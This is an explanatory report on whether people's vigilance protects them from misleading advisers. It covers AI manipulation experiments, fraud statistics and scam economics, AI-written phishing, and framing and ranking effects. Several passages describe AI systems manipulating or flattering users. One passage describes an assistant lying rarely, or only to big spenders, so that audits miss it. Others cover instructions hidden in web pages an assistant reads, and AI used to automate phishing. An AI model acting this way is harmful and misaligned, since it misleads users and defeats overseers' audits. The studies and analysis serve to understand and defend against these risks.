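In a 2026 study, Anthropic looked for harmful reliance in about 1.5 million real conversations with its Claude models. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. These conversations were more common on personal subjects, such as relationships. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion. The study measured the potential for harm and could not establish how many people were harmed, but it suggests that users' satisfaction is a poor guide to which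 conversations they should worry about.

### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

Manipulation is harder to spot when most of what an adviser says is helpful. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested this with 150 Americans, who used a GPT-4o chatbot to plan a week in Paris and to research a presentation about social media. The researchers scripted 10 of the chatbot's 28 messages to be manipulative. In one, it warmly recommended a hotel that was more expensive and rated lower than the alternative. In others, it flattered the user or claimed to remember the smell of bread.

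Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative. The researchers divided them into five groups of 30. Two groups read about manipulative tactics beforehand. Two others had a second AI that monitored the conversation and warned them through a barking cartoon dog.

| Help | Manipulative messages flagged | Steered choices that went the chatbot's way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
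| Briefing beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warnings that participants could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warnings that participants had to answer in writing | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Eighty per cent of participants flagged none of the manipulative messages. Only dismissable warnings clearly reduced how often people followed the chatbot. Half of the participants without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 per cent of those who got these warnings. But the warnings did not lead people to flag more messages or report more manipulation afterwards.

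People can therefore resist manipulation without reporting that they have noticed it. Participants may have seen no point in flagging a message when the dog had already barked at it, but that would not explain why they reported no more manipulation at the end. Participants also did not always resist the manipulation they noticed. They flagged the chatbot's claims to human experience more often than any other tactic, but still accepted 73 per cent of the suggestions that came with them.

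Accepting those suggestions was not always a mistake, since a suggestion can be good even if the chatbot pretends to have a personal memory. The choice of hotel is a clearer test of judgment, but participants did not have to pay for the room. The researchers also did not report whether the warnings made people reject good suggestions. This could easily happen, because in the group that could dismiss warnings, about four harmless messages per participant triggered one.

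Participants who trusted AI more were somewhat more likely to follow the steered suggestions (a correlation of 0.22) and less likely to report manipulation (−0.33). This fits the worry that trust makes people less vigilant. However, the researchers measured trust after the conversations, so being persuaded may have increased it.

### Who might betray the trust

How far users can rely on an assistant's record depends on what could go wrong. If the risk is that the company behind the assistant will decide to exploit them, a good record shows only that exploiting them has not been worthwhile so far, and the company can change the assistant's instructions overnight.

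An outsider might instead tamper with the assistant, for example by hiding instructions in a web page it reads. Marta's three years of good advice came from the assistant before anyone tampered with it, so she cannot infer from them what the outsider wants. The outsider loses nothing if the deception is discovered, so concern for reputation cannot deter this kind of attack. The energy company would lose Marta's trust, which can give it a reason to guard against such attacks.

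The assistant may also mislead people because of its own faults. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that training and personalisation can produce manipulative behaviour that no designer intended. The assistant's track record is more useful in this case, because accidental errors are not timed to benefit anyone. But it is a good guide only for similar questions and the same version of the system. OpenAI once withdrew an update to ChatGPT after it began excessively validating users' harmful or delusional statements, and people who relied on their experience of the earlier version had no reason to expect this.

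### What other people can catch

Marta does not have to catch every error herself. Kubsch observes that a scientist's checks don't have to be perfect, because someone else may catch what one person misses. Other users, rival AI systems and auditors could likewise catch her assistant's errors that she misses, and a company that expected them to do so would have more to lose by lying.

A rival assistant helps most if its errors are unrelated to the first assistant's. In that case, if each is wrong once in 1,000 answers, both will be wrong on the same question once in a million. If a tenth of their errors come from a source they share, such as a popular but mistaken web page, that rises to about once in 10,000. Marta would also have to ask the rival, and she has little reason to if she doesn't realise how much is at stake.

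Rare deception can escape auditors. If an assistant lies in one conversation out of 10,000, an auditor who tests 1,000 conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of encountering a lie. A 95 per cent chance would take about 30,000 tests, and the auditor would still have to recognise the lie. If the assistant lied only to people who were about to spend a lot of money, ordinary test questions would never reveal it.

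Personal advice is hard to compare between users, because a neighbour who got different advice may just have a different house. Auditors would need to see real conversations, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82 per cent of people considered their chatbot conversations sensitive. They suggest that an independent monitor could run on the user's device, but warn that it could itself steer people, so it would need auditing too.

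Some of an adviser's errors may never come to light. If the assistant promises Marta that replacing her boiler will save her money over fifteen years, she will never know exactly what keeping it would have cost. She can sometimes protect herself by asking the company to guarantee the savings in writing, which a company that knows its figures are false has good reason to refuse. Nobody can offer her a similar guarantee for advice about whether to leave her husband.

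## What fraud shows about the limits of vigilance

The energy company would lose business if its customers found out that it had misled Marta, but a fraudster can take her savings and disappear. Every year many people lose money this way to strangers, although they have a strong reason to check the stranger's story before paying. Their losses are the most obvious evidence against the claim that people are hard to mislead.

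### Losses, victims and targets

In 2025 Americans reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center that they had lost almost $20.9 billion, 26 per cent more than in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025*. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports 1,008,597 complaints and more than $17.7 billion in losses from fraud alone. Investment fraud was the costliest crime in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), at $8.65 billion.

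The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects reports from many more sources, counted 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses, up from 2.6 million and just over $12 billion the year before. Losses rose about twice as fast as reports. One reason was a sharp increase in the number of people who lost $100,000 or more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

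FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* reports that payment fraud losses in Britain reached £1.28 billion in 2025. More than half of that was unauthorised fraud, such as the use of stolen cards, which is poor evidence about persuasion. Victims lost £576.4 million, up 19 per cent, in frauds where they made the transfer themselves. The banks recorded more than 4 million cases of all kinds, but their trade body, UK Finance (2026), cautions that each case is a card or an account, not a person.

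Many victims never report the fraud. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates true American losses at $148.2 billion, more than seven times the FBI's figure, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

There is no official count of the people fraudsters approach, but nearly everyone with a phone or an email address gets scam messages. The FTC's 3 million reports equal about one for every 90 American adults. If the true number of victims were seven times as high, about 8 per cent of adults would have been victims in 2025. In Mercier's view, most targets refuse, and scammers have to search through enormous numbers of people to find the few who don't.

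That is a fair description of a single year, but small risks add up. Suppose Marta gets 200 scam messages a year and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling for each. Over 50 years, she has a 63 per cent chance of falling for at least one, even though she refuses almost all of them.

### Why a scam may be deliberately implausible

The best support for Mercier's reading is Herley's (2012) *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* The title refers to emails in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune in return for help getting it out of the country, and later asks for money. In one online collection, 51 per cent of such emails mentioned Nigeria and another 34 per cent mentioned other West African countries. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that almost everyone who uses the internet competently knows this scam. Scammers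 invent the rest of the story, so they could just as easily claim to be in another country, such as Switzerland.

Herley's explanation is that sending the emails costs almost nothing, but answering the people who reply takes a lot of work. Anyone who replies and later backs out has wasted the scammer's time. If a victim pays £2,000 and each correspondence costs £20, a respondent is worth pursuing only if

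chance of paying > 20 ÷ 2,000 = 1%

An absurd story deters the people who would have backed out later. In the invented example below, a scammer sends a million copies of either a plausible email or an absurd one.

| Email | People who reply | People who pay | Profit if follow-up costs £20 | Profit if follow-up costs 10p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 10,000 | 60 | −£80,000 | £119,000 |
| Absurd | 500 | 20 | £30,000 | £39,950 |

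At a cost of £20 per reply, the plausible email brings in three times as many victims but loses money, because only 0.6 per cent of the people who reply end up paying.

Herley inferred this from the scammer's incentives and had no data on how many people reply or pay. Scammers may copy emails that have worked before without knowing why. But copying would still favour absurd emails if they are the ones that make money.

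The analysis also implies that sceptical people protect the less sceptical. In one of Herley's examples, a successful attack earns nine times what a failed one costs, and the scammer is fairly good at guessing who will pay. If the share of people who would pay falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the share who lose money falls from about 8.2 to 0.34 per cent, a 24-fold drop. Most of the people who would still pay escape because looking for them costs the scammer too much.

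### When follow-up becomes cheap

If an AI can handle the whole correspondence for 10 pence, a respondent is worth pursuing if the chance that they will pay is above 0.005 per cent, or one in 20,000. The scammer in the example should then switch to the plausible email, which raises the number of victims from 20 to 60 even though nobody has become less vigilant. Losses can therefore be large and growing while the average person remains very hard to fool.

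Cheap follow-up also removes two protections. Scammers no longer need absurdity, so it stops being a common warning sign. People who string scammers along to waste their time, a tactic Herley thought could have a dramatic effect, would cost the scammer only 10 pence.

Scammers had not reached that point by 2025. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations, in which workers befriend or court strangers online for weeks before steering them into fake investments. Many of the workers are victims of human trafficking. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff did nothing but find targets and win their trust. If the £20 cost were split in the same proportions, an AI that did this work for 10 pence would cut the total to £2.70 and the threshold to about 0.14 per cent.

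The researchers interviewed 34 insiders from late 2024 onwards, and all of them said they used ChatGPT every day, for example to translate messages and draft replies. None described a fully automated scam. Trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI, though falling AI prices may since have changed that. Managers also left the final request for money to their most skilled staff.

The FBI received 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to The National CIO Review's *FBI Cybercrime Report Reveals $20.8 Billion Lost in 2025*. That is about 4 per cent of all reported losses. The true share is probably higher because victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI, but fraud was clearly growing for other reasons too.

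### Why careful people pay

CyberScoop reports that Americans over 60 made about 201,000 of the complaints to the FBI and lost nearly $7.75 billion. Their losses have risen by about 60 per cent since 2024, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. People over 60 are roughly a quarter of the population and made a fifth of the complaints, but they account for 37 per cent of the losses. Their average loss was about $38,600, compared with about $16,300 for everyone else. Unless older people report fraud much less often, the main difference seems to be that they have more money to lose.

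Romance-baiting scammers look for people who are both lonely and well off. Gressel and colleagues found that scammers drop anyone who has little money, rarely replies or keeps expressing doubts. These choices show whom scammers consider worth their time. A lonely person may judge a stranger's claims as well as anyone else but be more willing to answer the stranger's messages.

Those who remain then spend weeks or months with a person who remembers their birthday and never asks for anything. When the investment comes up, the scammer often lets the victim withdraw a small profit. Suppose Marta puts in £200, sees it grow to £230 and moves the money back to her bank. The £230 is real, and this is the most sensible test available to her, but it fails because the scammer controls the evidence she checks. Like the hostile adviser in Sobel's model, the scammer has told the truth while little was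 at stake.

Scammers usually apply pressure after the victim has come to trust them. They warn that an opportunity is about to close, or invent a fee that the victim must pay before withdrawing more money. If hurried people become more stubborn, as Mercier predicts, this pressure should backfire. Scammers keep using it, which is some evidence that it works, at least on people who already trust them.

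Some people are defrauded more than once. The FBI's report describes scams that target earlier victims, and Herley mentions offers to recover money lost in a previous fraud. Past victims are attractive targets because they have already shown they will pay. They may also want a recovery offer to be real more than anyone else would.

### AI compared with human scammers

Phishing emails imitate a trustworthy sender to get the reader to click a link or give away a password. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) report the best-known comparison of AI and human phishing in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. They sent emails to 101 people in four groups. Among those who got an ordinary phishing email, 12 per cent clicked. The figure was 54 per cent both for emails by human experts and for emails that an AI had tailored to each recipient, and 56 per cent when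 a person could correct the AI's work.

The researchers first reported the experiment in 2024, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, so it is older than its publication date suggests. With about 25 people in each group, it was too small to detect a moderate difference between AI and experts. Participants had also signed up to receive marketing emails, so they were expecting messages from strangers. AI's cost advantage is more certain, since an AI email cost about 4 cents, while researching and writing one by hand took about 34 minutes.

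A much larger test found AI less persuasive than people when the emails were personalised. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to about 7,700 university staff who knew that a phishing exercise was coming. Generic emails got clicks from about 4 per cent of recipients, whether a person or an AI had written them. Emails personalised by AI got clicks from 10 per cent, and those personalised by people got clicks from 24 per cent.

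The researchers chose fairly small models that could run on their own hardware, so the best models of 2026 would probably do better. But even these results favour AI for anyone who wants to send many emails. People needed almost 12 hours to write 100 personalised emails, which produced 24 clicks. The AI's emails cost about 3 cents each and produced 330 clicks.

Personal details seem to make people less vigilant. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails less suspicious the more personal they were (a correlation of −0.49 across 35 emails). When only people wrote emails, a message about your own work was evidence that the sender had put some effort into it, but it no longer is. But Czybik and colleagues found that the people with the most public information about them clicked least, possibly because the AI wrote them vaguer emails.

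These experiments also measure clicks, not payments. People who click are like those who reply to a scammer in Herley's analysis, and many of them would back out before losing anything.

Gressel and colleagues tested longer conversations by having 22 volunteers exchange messages for a week with two partners, one human and one AI. The volunteers believed both were human. They trusted the AI more, and when each partner finally asked them to install a harmless app, 46 per cent did so for the AI and 18 per cent for the human. The difference amounts to about six people, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, who lacked a real scammer's experience and incentives.

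Some participants did suspect the AI, usually because it knew so much. One asked about it directly and believed the answer. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which. The researchers suspect that hindsight influenced these answers, but guessing would have produced only about 11 correct ones. Most participants had probably noticed real differences and explained them away, as Levine's truth-default theory would predict.

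### Training people to spot phishing

If people miss signs they could have used, training might help. Many employers send staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this approach with more than 19,500 employees of an American healthcare organisation. Over eight months, training reduced the average failure rate by only 2 per cent. The choice of email mattered far more, since some fooled 1 or 2 per cent of recipients and others more than 30 per cent.

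The lessons had little chance to work because more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to click next time, but they may already have been more careful.

An earlier trial with 14,000 employees found that training made people slightly worse. A later one, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit, but according to Ho and colleagues, emails warning of consequences for future failures worked just as well. Similarly, a general warning about motives helped people resist AI persuaders. People may need a reminder that someone could be deceiving them more than they need lessons in how to tell. These trials also mainly counted clicks on fake emails, so an employee who ignored all email would get a perfect score.

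Failures in the same trial were widespread rather than confined to a few gullible people. During the eight months, 56 per cent of employees clicked at least once. More than a quarter did so at least twice and nearly a tenth three times or more, according to SC Media UK's *Research*. If everyone had received eight emails and been equally likely to click, the 56 per cent figure would imply that only about 18 per cent clicked twice or more, and 4 per cent three times or more. So some people are more vulnerable than others, or just read more of their email. But most of those who clicked did so only once, and these one-time clickers made up more than a quarter of the workforce. Mercier's picture of a vigilant majority and a gullible few therefore fits large payments better than clicks.

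Software can do some of the checking. In Heiding and colleagues' 2024 tests, a language model flagged 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 genuine ones, though 18 is too few to rule out a troublesome rate of false alarms. Romance-baiting is harder to catch. Gressel and colleagues tried three commercial content filters on 250 simulated conversations, and the filters flagged only a few, all for the wrong reason. Such conversations contain nothing but kindness for weeks, so neither the victim nor a filter that checks each message separately finds anything wrong.

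### Fraud and political belief

People have a strong reason to check before they invest their savings, yet some still trust a fraudster. They can presumably be wrong about politics too, where they gain less from checking because a voter with a false belief about a tax, for example, usually loses nothing by it. This counts heavily against the strong claim that ordinary judgment is enough protection. It doesn't refute the modest claim, because fraudsters can't influence whomever they like. They have to try many people, and they abandon most of them.

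Political persuaders usually need to win over many more people than fraudsters do. If a scam aimed at 5 million people fools one in 10,000, and each of the 500 victims loses £2,000, it makes £1 million. A political campaign with the same success rate would gain 500 votes, enough to decide only an exceptionally close election. The success of fraud is therefore weak evidence that anyone could mislead a majority.

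Fraud victims also usually find out that they were deceived, when they can't withdraw their money. They can then complain to the police and warn others. Someone who believes a false story about immigration may never find out, so no official body could count the victims, and a lack of complaints wouldn't show that few people were deceived. However, political claims usually meet public opposition. Romance-baiting scammers avoid contradiction by moving the conversation to a private app early on, and a political persuader who worked through private conversations with an AI would also face less of it than one who bought advertisements.

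Herley's calculation applies most directly to political groups that need only a few people, such as an extremist movement looking for recruits. If each recruit were worth £2,000 and each AI conversation cost 10 pence, the movement could afford up to 20,000 conversations per recruit.

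## Influence through selection, framing and ranking

Most frauds require a lie at some point, even if only about where the money goes, and a careful victim has some chance of catching it. But people can also be influenced by which facts someone mentions, in what order and in what words, and a person who works this way may never need to lie. Checking whether their claims are plausible doesn't reveal what they left out.

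Suppose two candidates for mayor, Ruiz and Holt, disagree about buses and crime, and Marta asks her AI assistant, "What should I know about this election?" If the assistant writes mostly about crime, this is agenda setting, which is influence over what people think about rather than what they conclude. The assistant could also accurately say either that Ruiz's bus plan would cost the average household £90 a year or that it would halve the wait at the stop. Influence through such a choice is called framing. If the assistant lists Holt's programme first, Marta may stop reading before she reaches Ruiz's. This is a ranking effect, a change in what people read, believe or choose because of an item's position in a list.

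Agenda setting alone could change her vote. In the table, she marks each candidate out of ten on each issue, and a candidate's overall score depends on how much each issue counts to her.

| Candidate | Buses | Crime | Overall if buses count for 60% | Overall if buses count for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz | 8 | 3 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Holt | 4 | 6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |

Marta switches from Ruiz to Holt without changing her mind about either candidate on either issue, so she has accepted no new claim that she could have checked.

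Vigilance can still help a little here. An assistant that puts crime first implies that crime matters most, and Marta could question that as she would any other claim. But she would have to notice the implication and know what else the assistant could have put first, and people who ask such a broad question usually don't.

About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42 per cent of those users search for information with them, according to a survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) reports that language models rarely named politicians or parties in reply to neutral questions about American elections, but that they always answered the question "What issues should I care the most about during American elections?"

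### Evidence from news and wording

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named agenda setting in a 1972 paper on the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and compared the answers with how much coverage each issue got in the media those voters used. The correlation was 0.97, but it was based on only five broad issues, and journalists may have covered what voters already cared about.

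Experiments by Shanto Iyengar, Donald Kinder and Mark Peters in the early 1980s ruled out that explanation. The researchers secretly added stories to some television news broadcasts and had residents of New Haven watch the news over several days. Among viewers who saw extra stories about weaknesses in America's defences, defence rose from sixth to second in a ranking of eight national problems. These viewers also gave defence more weight when they judged President Carter's overall performance, much as Marta does with crime in the table.

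King, Schneer and White (2017) tested the effect outside the laboratory in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*. They recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets and had groups of them publish articles on an agreed subject, such as immigration, on randomly chosen dates. Over the following week, Twitter users wrote 13,166 more posts about the broad policy area, equal to 62.7 per cent of a normal day's posts, or an increase of about 9 per cent over the week. The Harvard Gazette reports that three outlets were enough for the effect, and that the articles could also shift the balance of opinion in these posts by several percentage points. The experiment measured what people discussed in public, which may differ from what they privately thought important.

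In a classic 1981 paper on framing, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the certain option was worded as "200 people will be saved", 72 per cent chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When the same option was worded as "400 people will die", 22 per cent chose it.

Responding differently to two equivalent descriptions can be reasonable, even though it looks like a failure of judgment, because a speaker's choice of words often carries information. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson found in 2003 that people are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full. A listener who hears "half empty" and infers that someone has been drinking from the glass is reasoning well. Marta might likewise infer from the £90 figure that cost is the most important thing about the bus plan. That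 inference would be sensible if a well-informed friend had chosen the figure, but a mistake if Holt's campaign had.

### Search rankings

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson made the best-known claim about ranking in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015). In experiments with more than 4,500 undecided voters in the United States and India, they found that biased search rankings could shift voting preferences by 20 per cent or more.

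That percentage is easy to misread. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, used the same kind of measure in experiments on three topics unrelated to elections, including whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous. They accepted only people without strong beliefs on the subject and gave them up to 15 minutes with an imitation of Google. Everyone could reach the same 30 real web pages, but the order favoured one side, favoured the other, or alternated between them.

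Among the 246 people who saw a biased order, 124 favoured the promoted side before searching and 155 did afterwards. Epstein and Li report this as a 25 per cent shift because the number grew by a quarter. As a share of everyone who saw a biased order, it is about 13 percentage points, which is still a large effect for a change in order alone. On Epstein and Li's measure, the shifts for the other two topics were 30.9 and 17.8 per cent. Zweig recounts in *Watching the watchers* that Epstein has told the public that "as many as 80%" of voters in some groups can be shifted, a figure that is also easy to misread as a share of everyone in the group.

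Participants may have judged each page well. Someone who reads five good articles about the dangers of AI and none about its uses should become more worried. If participants made a mistake, it was treating the first few pages as a fair sample. In the AI experiment, 38 per cent of participants noticed some bias in the results, but noticing may not help much. In one of the 2015 experiments, the 8.6 per cent who recognised the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than the rest, perhaps because they had read more of the slanted pages.

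Repetition increases the effect. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reports an experiment with 202 people in which the shift grew from 14.3 per cent after one biased search to 22.6 per cent after three.

Following a search engine's order is usually reasonable, just as it is reasonable to rely on an adviser with a good record. If this is why rankings influence people, they should rely less on the order once they learn that it is slanted. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues tested this in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2018), using experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Biased rankings shifted preferences by 39.0 per cent without a warning, 22.1 per cent with a simple warning and 13.8 per cent with a detailed one. People who saw warnings spent more time on results further down the page. Only alternating the two sides' results removed the effect completely.

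### Social media feeds

A social media feed is also a ranking, but its users have not asked a question and may not think of the order as advice. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) altered the feeds of 1,256 American users of X (formerly Twitter) for a week during the 2024 campaign. They used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or contempt for democratic norms, then showed some users fewer of these posts and others more.

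Users who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group, on a 100-degree scale. Those who saw more, an average of only 11 extra posts a day, became 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Afterwards, 74 per cent of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

The effects are small, and earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found none on political attitudes. In those studies, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, turned off reshared posts or showed people less from sources they agreed with. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the chronological-feed result. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks.

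Switching the feed algorithm on made people who had not been using it 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as crime, immigration and inflation. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, but their party loyalties did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on people who had been using it. The algorithm had promoted conservative activists, and some users had begun to follow them, so those accounts stayed in their feeds after it was switched off.

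An experiment that removes an influence can therefore miss effects the influence has already had. The comparison is imperfect, because only 24 per cent of participants were using the chronological feed beforehand, and people who reject a platform's default may differ from other users. But the change in priorities is agenda setting, and part of it lasted through accounts that users believed they had chosen themselves.

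The longest feed experiment found smaller effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative algorithms on 9,386 people using Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Most promoted posts meant to appeal across party lines, and one added reliable news. Together they reduced hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on what people knew about the news. The software worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones.

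### Suggestions while people write

AI can also influence people by suggesting what they might say. In a 2023 experiment with GPT-3, a now outdated model, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested how to continue each sentence and secretly favoured one side. These participants were about twice as likely as people who wrote alone to write a paragraph supporting that side, and more likely to hold that view afterwards. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that most did not notice the bias. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

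Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues confirmed the effect in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's side. The same suggestions had less effect when people read them as fixed text, so the information in them cannot fully explain the shift.

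A likely reason is that people scrutinise their own words less. In the advice experiments described earlier, participants favoured an arbitrary number once they believed it was their own answer. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence also has some reason to think of it as theirs. Their preference for their own opinions, which normally protects them from persuasion, then helps the persuader.

Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. General warnings, by contrast, cut the influence of openly argumentative chatbots by about half. Perhaps a warning helps only if people can recognise when someone is trying to persuade them.

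### Emphasis and omission in AI answers

Search engines increasingly put an AI-written summary above their results. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people imitation search pages on four disputed health topics. A summary that stressed benefits or harms moved attitudes in its direction by about 0.25 standard deviations, compared with a page without a summary. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, but position did not clearly affect what people intended to do or which policies they supported. On several measures, the summaries had more influence on people who trusted AI more.

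Unlike the summaries that Xu and colleagues slanted on purpose, ordinary AI summaries may make the news less partisan. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles from 15 outlets across the political spectrum. The source articles supported about 83 per cent of the summaries' sentences, and the summaries were less partisan, angry and fearful than the articles. In an earlier test with weaker models, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), between 14.5 and 34.5 per cent of summaries changed the framing of the original, but the changes went in both directions.

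A calmer tone does not guarantee a fairer choice of facts. If an outlet leaves out whatever embarrasses its party, a summary of its article will leave that out too. The summary may also lose the angry tone that would have shown readers which side the outlet was on.

Chatbots can also cite partisan sources without identifying them as partisan. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit by NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites. Of 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots, 48.2 per cent cited at least one site that looked like a local newspaper but had undisclosed or little-known political ties. Only one answer described such a site as partisan.

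Assistants that remember their users can also vary their emphasis from user to user. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit in five American states just before the 2026 midterms. The researchers sent the same questions through the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users, twice with the system's memory on and twice with it off. They then had two other language models rate each answer's slant, withholding the memory setting that had produced it.

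With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The slant seemed to come from what ChatGPT emphasised, since its tone and sources hardly differed.

A slant this small would probably change few votes, and some of it may be useful tailoring. If Marta has often complained about late buses, an answer that says more about buses serves her well, even though it happens to favour Ruiz. But she couldn't see what the assistant told her neighbour, so she couldn't tell helpful tailoring from flattery or from a company's preference.

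### Whether rival sources still provide a check

Framing has limits in ordinary politics. James Druckman showed in 2001 that a frame which changed opinions when it came from a credible source, such as the *New York Times*, had no effect when it came from the *National Enquirer*, a gossip tabloid. Druckman and Dennis Chong found in 2007 that strong frames from opposing sides largely cancelled out when people heard both, and that repeating a weak frame did not make it as effective as a strong one.

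The choice of which story people see may also affect their factual beliefs more than their attitudes. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, to show readers either a true story that crime was falling or a false one that it was rising, placed at the top of the page. Of those who saw the true story, 68.5 per cent knew that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2 per cent of those who saw the false one. But the two groups felt equally safe walking at night and were equally likely to support facial recognition in public places. One story on one visit is a weak test of agenda setting, which usually works through repetition.

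The same experiment suggests that distrust of the source is a weaker protection than Druckman's results imply, at least for facts. When the stories appeared as sponsored content from an invented site called TruthExpress, the difference in knowledge was still 23.7 points. *Influence of unknown media on public opinion* likewise found that unfamiliar outlets, once read, influence people about as much as mainstream ones. The influence of unfamiliar outlets is limited because people avoid them. An assistant that draws on such a site removes that protection, because the user never decides whether to visit it.

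Epstein and Li argue that a dominant search engine is more dangerous than a biased advertisement, because a rival can answer an advertisement but nobody else can reorder the engine's results. They put the leading engine's share of searches outside mainland China at about 92 per cent. An AI assistant could have more influence over what people see, since a search page at least shows users the links they don't open. *First Impressions* (2026) cites research finding that people who see AI summaries are less likely to click on the links below them.

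A choice of several assistants would help less than a choice of several newspapers if the assistants all leaned the same way. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, compared the positions of six language models with those of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. No model clearly favored one party across all issues, but all six came closest to the Social Democrats. Each person may also consult only one assistant, which could make its omissions hard to notice. Fox viewers noticed what their usual channel had left out only after watching CNN for a month.

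An assistant can create competition between frames by giving both sides' best arguments in one answer, as the alternating search results did. Many people would then hear more rival frames than they do now. But the balance would depend on the company that runs the assistant, whereas competing newspapers and parties each have their own reason to mention what the others leave out.

How much competition an assistant removes therefore depends on the subject. In a prominent election, users will hear about the issues it omits from opponents, advertisements and relatives, even if they don't ask, so one assistant alone probably couldn't control the agenda of a national campaign. Few people will volunteer the other side of a contest for the local water board, and even fewer will tell Marta that repairing her boiler would have been cheaper than a heat pump. She could ask the assistant what it left out,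 or how Ruiz's supporters would have answered her question. Either request takes a few seconds, but the first answer gives her no reason to think of asking.
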